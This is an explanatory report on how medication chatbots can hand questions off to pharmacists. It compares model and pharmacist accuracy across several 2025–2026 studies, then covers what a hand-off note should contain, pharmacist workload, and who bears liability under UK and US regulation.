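A hand-off helps only if the pharmacist can do something the model can't. In learning to defer, that advantage is accuracy, so the system hands off the questions that pharmacists get right more often than the model does. But in two studies from 2025, models and pharmacists were given the same cases, and the pharmacists did not clearly do better.

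### An exam for pharmacists and models

Yang, Bian and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Level and Beyond*, tested prescription review, in which a pharmacist checks a prescription for mistakes such as a wrong dose or a duplicated ingredient. Their test, RxBench, has 2,259 questions from training textbooks for clinical pharmacists. Eighteen models answered the full set, and 27 hospital pharmacists sat a sample of 100 questions. These are the results on the sample, with the pharmacists' averages by rank:

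| Type of question | Pharmacists | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| 51 with one right answer | 83.3–90.2% correct | 94.1% (Grok-4) |
| 10 with several right answers | 20.0–23.3% fully correct | 80.0% (Qwen3-235B) |
| 39 short-answer | 0.245–0.322 out of 1 | 0.431 (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The first gap is small. Grok-4 got 48 of the 51 questions right, and the most senior pharmacists averaged 46. The second gap appears very large, but it comes from only ten questions, and the pharmacists usually chose most of the right options without getting the exact set. Everyone scored badly on the short answers, partly because any answer that named the wrong type of error got zero.

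The exam also suited the models. The pharmacists had two hours, or 72 seconds a question, and no reference books, whereas at work they can look up a dose or phone the ward. The models may have seen some of the textbooks in training. Even so, the results make it hard to argue that a pharmacist knows more textbook pharmacology than a leading model, especially as models have improved since. But GPT-4o, a weaker model, scored below every rank of pharmacist on the short answers.

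### Working together

In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025) tested whether pharmacists do better with a model's help. They planted 91 errors in 40 invented hospital cases from 16 specialties. Six pharmacists reviewed cases with and without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, and the model also reviewed the cases on its own.

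Pharmacists working with the model caught 66% of the errors that could cause serious harm. The model alone caught 52%, and pharmacists alone caught about two-thirds as many as they did with the model. Across all errors, the pharmacists' accuracy was 61% with the model and 46% without it. But there were only six pharmacists, and the overall difference between the three arrangements could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38).

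The pharmacists did worse with the model on dosing errors, however, identifying 43% of them compared with 52% alone. Ong and colleagues point out that dosing rules vary between regions and hospitals, and that the model's training was not limited to current guidelines. They compare the drop with research in which wrong AI predictions made radiologists less accurate. A chatbot that passes on its own conclusion about a dose could mislead a pharmacist in the same way.

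### Spotting a problem and naming it

In the NHS study by Normand and colleagues, the model was better at spotting medication problems than at solving them, and the detailed results show where it went wrong. Their system used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from August 2025, to read the coded health records of 277 patients. A clinician then judged its output:

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
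| Patients with a real issue that the system flagged | 206 of 206 |
| Patients without one that it wrongly flagged | 12 of 71 |
| Flagged patients whose issues it identified fully and correctly | 121 of 206 (58.7%) |
| Of those 121, patients for whom it also proposed the right action | 71 |

The model got both the issues and the action right for 71 of the 206 patients who needed help, or 34%. For all 206, at least one issue it raised was real, so a pharmacist who looked would always have found a real problem.

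The first two rows probably overstate the system's accuracy. The clinician saw its output before judging each case, which makes agreement more likely. When the team ran the system again, it often flagged patients it had previously cleared. The rerun rates imply that it would correctly flag about 199 of the 206 patients with an issue and wrongly flag about 26 of the 71 without one. It would still miss few patients, but more than a third of those without an issue would get an unneeded hand-off.

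Only 25 of the 178 failures involved wrong facts. In three of these, the system misidentified the ingredients of Monomil XL, a brand of angina tablet, an error that a database lookup could fix. The other 153 failures concerned context. One woman had prescriptions for 2.5 mg and 1.25 mg ramipril tablets because her dose was 3.75 mg and no single tablet contains that amount. The system called this a duplication and recommended stopping the smaller tablet, although its instructions had warned that doctors often combine strengths.

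In another case, the system detected that a patient was taking methotrexate with an anti-inflammatory painkiller, a combination that can be dangerous, and recommended withholding the methotrexate. The clinician would have asked the specialist first, because stopping it could bring a serious illness back. For a 76-year-old woman on amitriptyline, the system recommended stopping the drug at once, but she needed to reduce it gradually.

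This is partly because the prompt asked for decisive action and did not count a referral without a specific action as an intervention. These instructions ruled out what a cautious chatbot should do in the methotrexate case. The clinician rated nearly 92% of the failures as likely to cause no harm or mild harm. But these recommendations were meant for a professional to review, and a patient who read "stop the 1.25 mg tablet" might simply stop taking it.

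### Reasons to hand off besides knowledge

If knowledge were the only reason to involve a pharmacist, better models would gradually remove the need. A model can also lack a fact, a power or a legal position that a professional has:

| What the model lacks | Example | Would a better model help? |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | A new drug with little published guidance | Often |
| Records | Whether last month's kidney test allows the usual dose | Only if it can see the test |
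| Authority | Replacing a blood pressure tablet that causes a cough | No |
| Responsibility | Deciding that a risky combination is worth continuing | No |

Where the model should send the person depends on the reason for the hand-off. A pharmacist who doesn't know the person and can't open their record has no more access to last month's kidney test than the chatbot does, so questions about it should go to the surgery that ordered it. In many places, a pharmacist also can't replace a prescribed tablet without contacting the prescriber.

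Access to records is of limited help. The NHS system had an average of about a thousand recorded events per patient, but no free-text notes. It sometimes treated a prescription as proof that the patient had taken the drug, which a pharmacist can check by asking the patient.

Giving the user the reason for the hand-off also helps. If the model says "I can't see your kidney test, and the safe dose depends on it," the user knows what to ask for and why the call is worth making.

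### What to put in the message

A useful hand-off identifies the products and doses, when the person took them, what the worry is, what to do in the meantime and how soon to act. Suppose someone on warfarin has just started an antibiotic from the dentist. Metronidazole can strengthen warfarin's effect and cause bleeding, so somebody may need to adjust the warfarin and bring forward the next INR, a blood test of how slowly the blood clots. The chatbot could write a note for the user to read out or show:

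> I take 3 mg of warfarin every evening at 6. My dentist prescribed metronidazole, 400 mg three times a day, and I have taken two doses today. I take nothing else. My last INR was 2.6, three weeks ago. I have no bleeding or new bruises. Does my warfarin dose need to change, and when should I have a blood test?

The user needs separate instructions to call the pharmacy or the clinic that manages their warfarin before the 6 pm dose, and not to stop either medicine on their own. If nobody answers, a user in England can call NHS 111. The user also needs advice on when people taking blood thinners should get urgent help, because bleeding or a head injury can't wait for a call back.

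The note sets the deadline by the next dose, which is easier to act on than "soon". It also phrases the concern as a question, because a pharmacist who reads "warfarin dose too high, reduce to 2 mg" may start from that answer. Both the dosing results from Singapore and the agreement between the NHS clinician and the system suggest that a model's conclusion can influence a professional's judgment. The facts in the note should come from the user, and anything the model has guessed should be marked as a guess. The note should also include any advice the chatbot has already given, because the pharmacist may have to correct it.

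### Asking the user to carry it, or sending it

Most chatbots leave the user to pass the message on. This needs no connection to a pharmacy, works in any country and lets the user decide what to share, but it also loses information. In the British experiment with 1,298 adults, people often left the right condition out of their final answer after it had come up in the chat, even though they answered immediately afterwards. Someone at a busy counter may remember "something about my antibiotic" and forget the warfarin. A written note prevents much of this, provided the user shows it to the pharmacist.

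Alternatively, the chatbot can send the summary to a pharmacist, with the user's permission. The pharmacist can then check the dispensing record and call back, so the user doesn't have to start the conversation. But if the message reaches the pharmacy's inbox at closing time on Saturday, the user may wait at home believing that somebody is dealing with it when nobody has read it. Until a named person accepts the case, the chatbot should treat the hand-off as unfinished and keep telling the user whom to phone.

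Most published designs in which a pharmacist backs up the model are proposals. Ong and colleagues describe two for hospitals. In one, the model reviews each chart and leaves a note for the pharmacist. In the other, meant for hospitals short of pharmacists, the model screens the orders first and the pharmacist sees only those it flags. The second saves more time, but nobody reviews the orders that the model wrongly passes. The Finnish emergency contraception prototype, which includes a summary for checkout staff, comes closer to what a chatbot user would need.

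### Who turns up, and who has time

Little is known about how many people follow a chatbot's advice to see a pharmacist. Most of the triage tests used invented patients, so they couldn't measure how often real patients forget to call or find the pharmacy closed. A developer could begin to find out by asking users the next day whether they reached a pharmacist and what the pharmacist told them. People who ignored the advice may also ignore that question, so a pharmacy's log of the hand-offs it receives would provide a more reliable count.

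A message that reaches a professional may still have little effect. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a randomized trial published in June 2026, includes a review of 1,000 cases in which a model raised a red alert. The alert meant that the model had classified the information a clinician recorded as wrong or harmful. An expert panel rated 91.8% of the model's outputs as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases and partly in 57.3%, and the panel thought 71.6% of their decisions were not justified. The trial found no evidence that the system improved the correct use of antibiotics.

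The panel may have been too harsh, since a treating clinician can know things that aren't in the record. The clinicians were also receiving alerts about their own decisions, which people tend to resist more than a patient's question. Still, the result is a reason to track what the pharmacist did, as well as whether the message arrived.

Unneeded hand-offs also take pharmacists' time away from the needed ones. The earlier example model, with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, handed off 1,400 of 10,000 questions, about two-thirds of them needlessly. If half of those users contact a pharmacist and each conversation takes five minutes, pharmacists spend about 58 hours on them. A good summary that cut each conversation to three minutes would reduce the total to 35 hours.

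Five minutes is an assumption, but the shortage of time is real. Normand and colleagues note that the NHS already lacks the capacity to meet its targets for medication reviews. A user whose nearest pharmacy is an hour away may also be unable to follow the advice to "ask your pharmacist today". Before ending the conversation, a chatbot should find out whether the user can reach the service it recommends.

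### Who answers for the advice

A pharmacist who takes over a question from a chatbot may also be blamed if the chatbot fails. Bone (2026), in *Pharmacists could become AI 'liability sinks', warns Pharmacists’ Defence Association*, reports a speech on 11 October by Mark DasGupta, a director of the association, which represents pharmacists in the UK. A liability sink is a person who bears the legal consequences when a system fails. DasGupta is concerned about the period when AI regulation is still at an early stage.

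A hand-off could leave the pharmacist with the blame for a chatbot's mistake. For example, a chatbot might tell someone that a combination of medicines is probably fine but to check with a pharmacist. The person asks at the counter but leaves out one of the medicines, and the pharmacist agrees. If the person comes to harm, the company can point to its advice to consult a professional, while the pharmacist, who never saw the chat, could lose their licence. A written summary of the chat would help the pharmacist give better advice, but it could also make their position worse, because they would have had the warning in writing.

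The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), which advises the UK government, published its recommendations on 10 September. According to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, the commission wants manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators to have distinct responsibilities. Sales contracts between manufacturers and providers should set out who controls which risks, so that frontline staff don't bear all the responsibility. Patients should have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard.

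Medical Protection, which defends doctors in legal cases, welcomed the commission's recognition of the liability sink but was disappointed that it did not specifically recommend updating product liability law. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The response sets out first steps, so most of the work is still to come.

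Contracts can settle who is responsible when a pharmacy chain buys a chatbot. They help much less when someone uses a general chatbot at home and then walks into a pharmacy, because the pharmacy has no agreement with the developer. Guidance from NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, also concerns AI used in NHS settings. The pharmacy regulator and other health bodies have promised principles on AI, as Bone reports in *Pharmacy regulator among health bodies committing to joint guidance on AI regulations* (2026), but these will cover its use by professionals. Pharmacists also need to know their duties to a customer who arrives with a chatbot's answer.

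Recommendations from a meeting at Harvard Medical School would keep clinicians legally responsible for clinical decisions and have technology companies accept some responsibility for outcomes when patients use their products. Dividing the blame is harder when a patient has consulted both a chatbot and a pharmacist, but a log of what the chatbot sent and what the pharmacist received would give a court some evidence.

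In the United States, whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device depends largely on what the company says the software is for. Software intended for diagnosis or treatment can count as a device. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision-support software, but only if it advises health professionals and lets them check the basis for its advice, so software that advises patients directly can't use the exemption.

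General chatbots mostly avoid the rules in another way. A legal commentary in the National Law Review argues that a chatbot has no discernible medical purpose unless its developer, or a company using it in a product, promotes it as a source of medical advice. The Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) disagrees in the case of ChatGPT Health, arguing that OpenAI can't escape regulation just by marketing it as something other than a diagnostic tool, particularly when the company knows that people ask health questions. The article adds that the FDA leaves these chatbots unregulated in practice. The Minnesota Medical Association's *MMA AI Task Force Summary Report and Recommendations* (2026) describes other agencies' authority over them as limited.

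Medical device rules may discourage good hand-offs. Advertising a chatbot as able to judge when someone on warfarin needs a pharmacist comes close to claiming a medical purpose, which could bring the product under those rules. A company that instead prints "not a substitute for professional advice" under every reply is less likely to fall under them, whether or not the line helps users decide what to do before their next dose.
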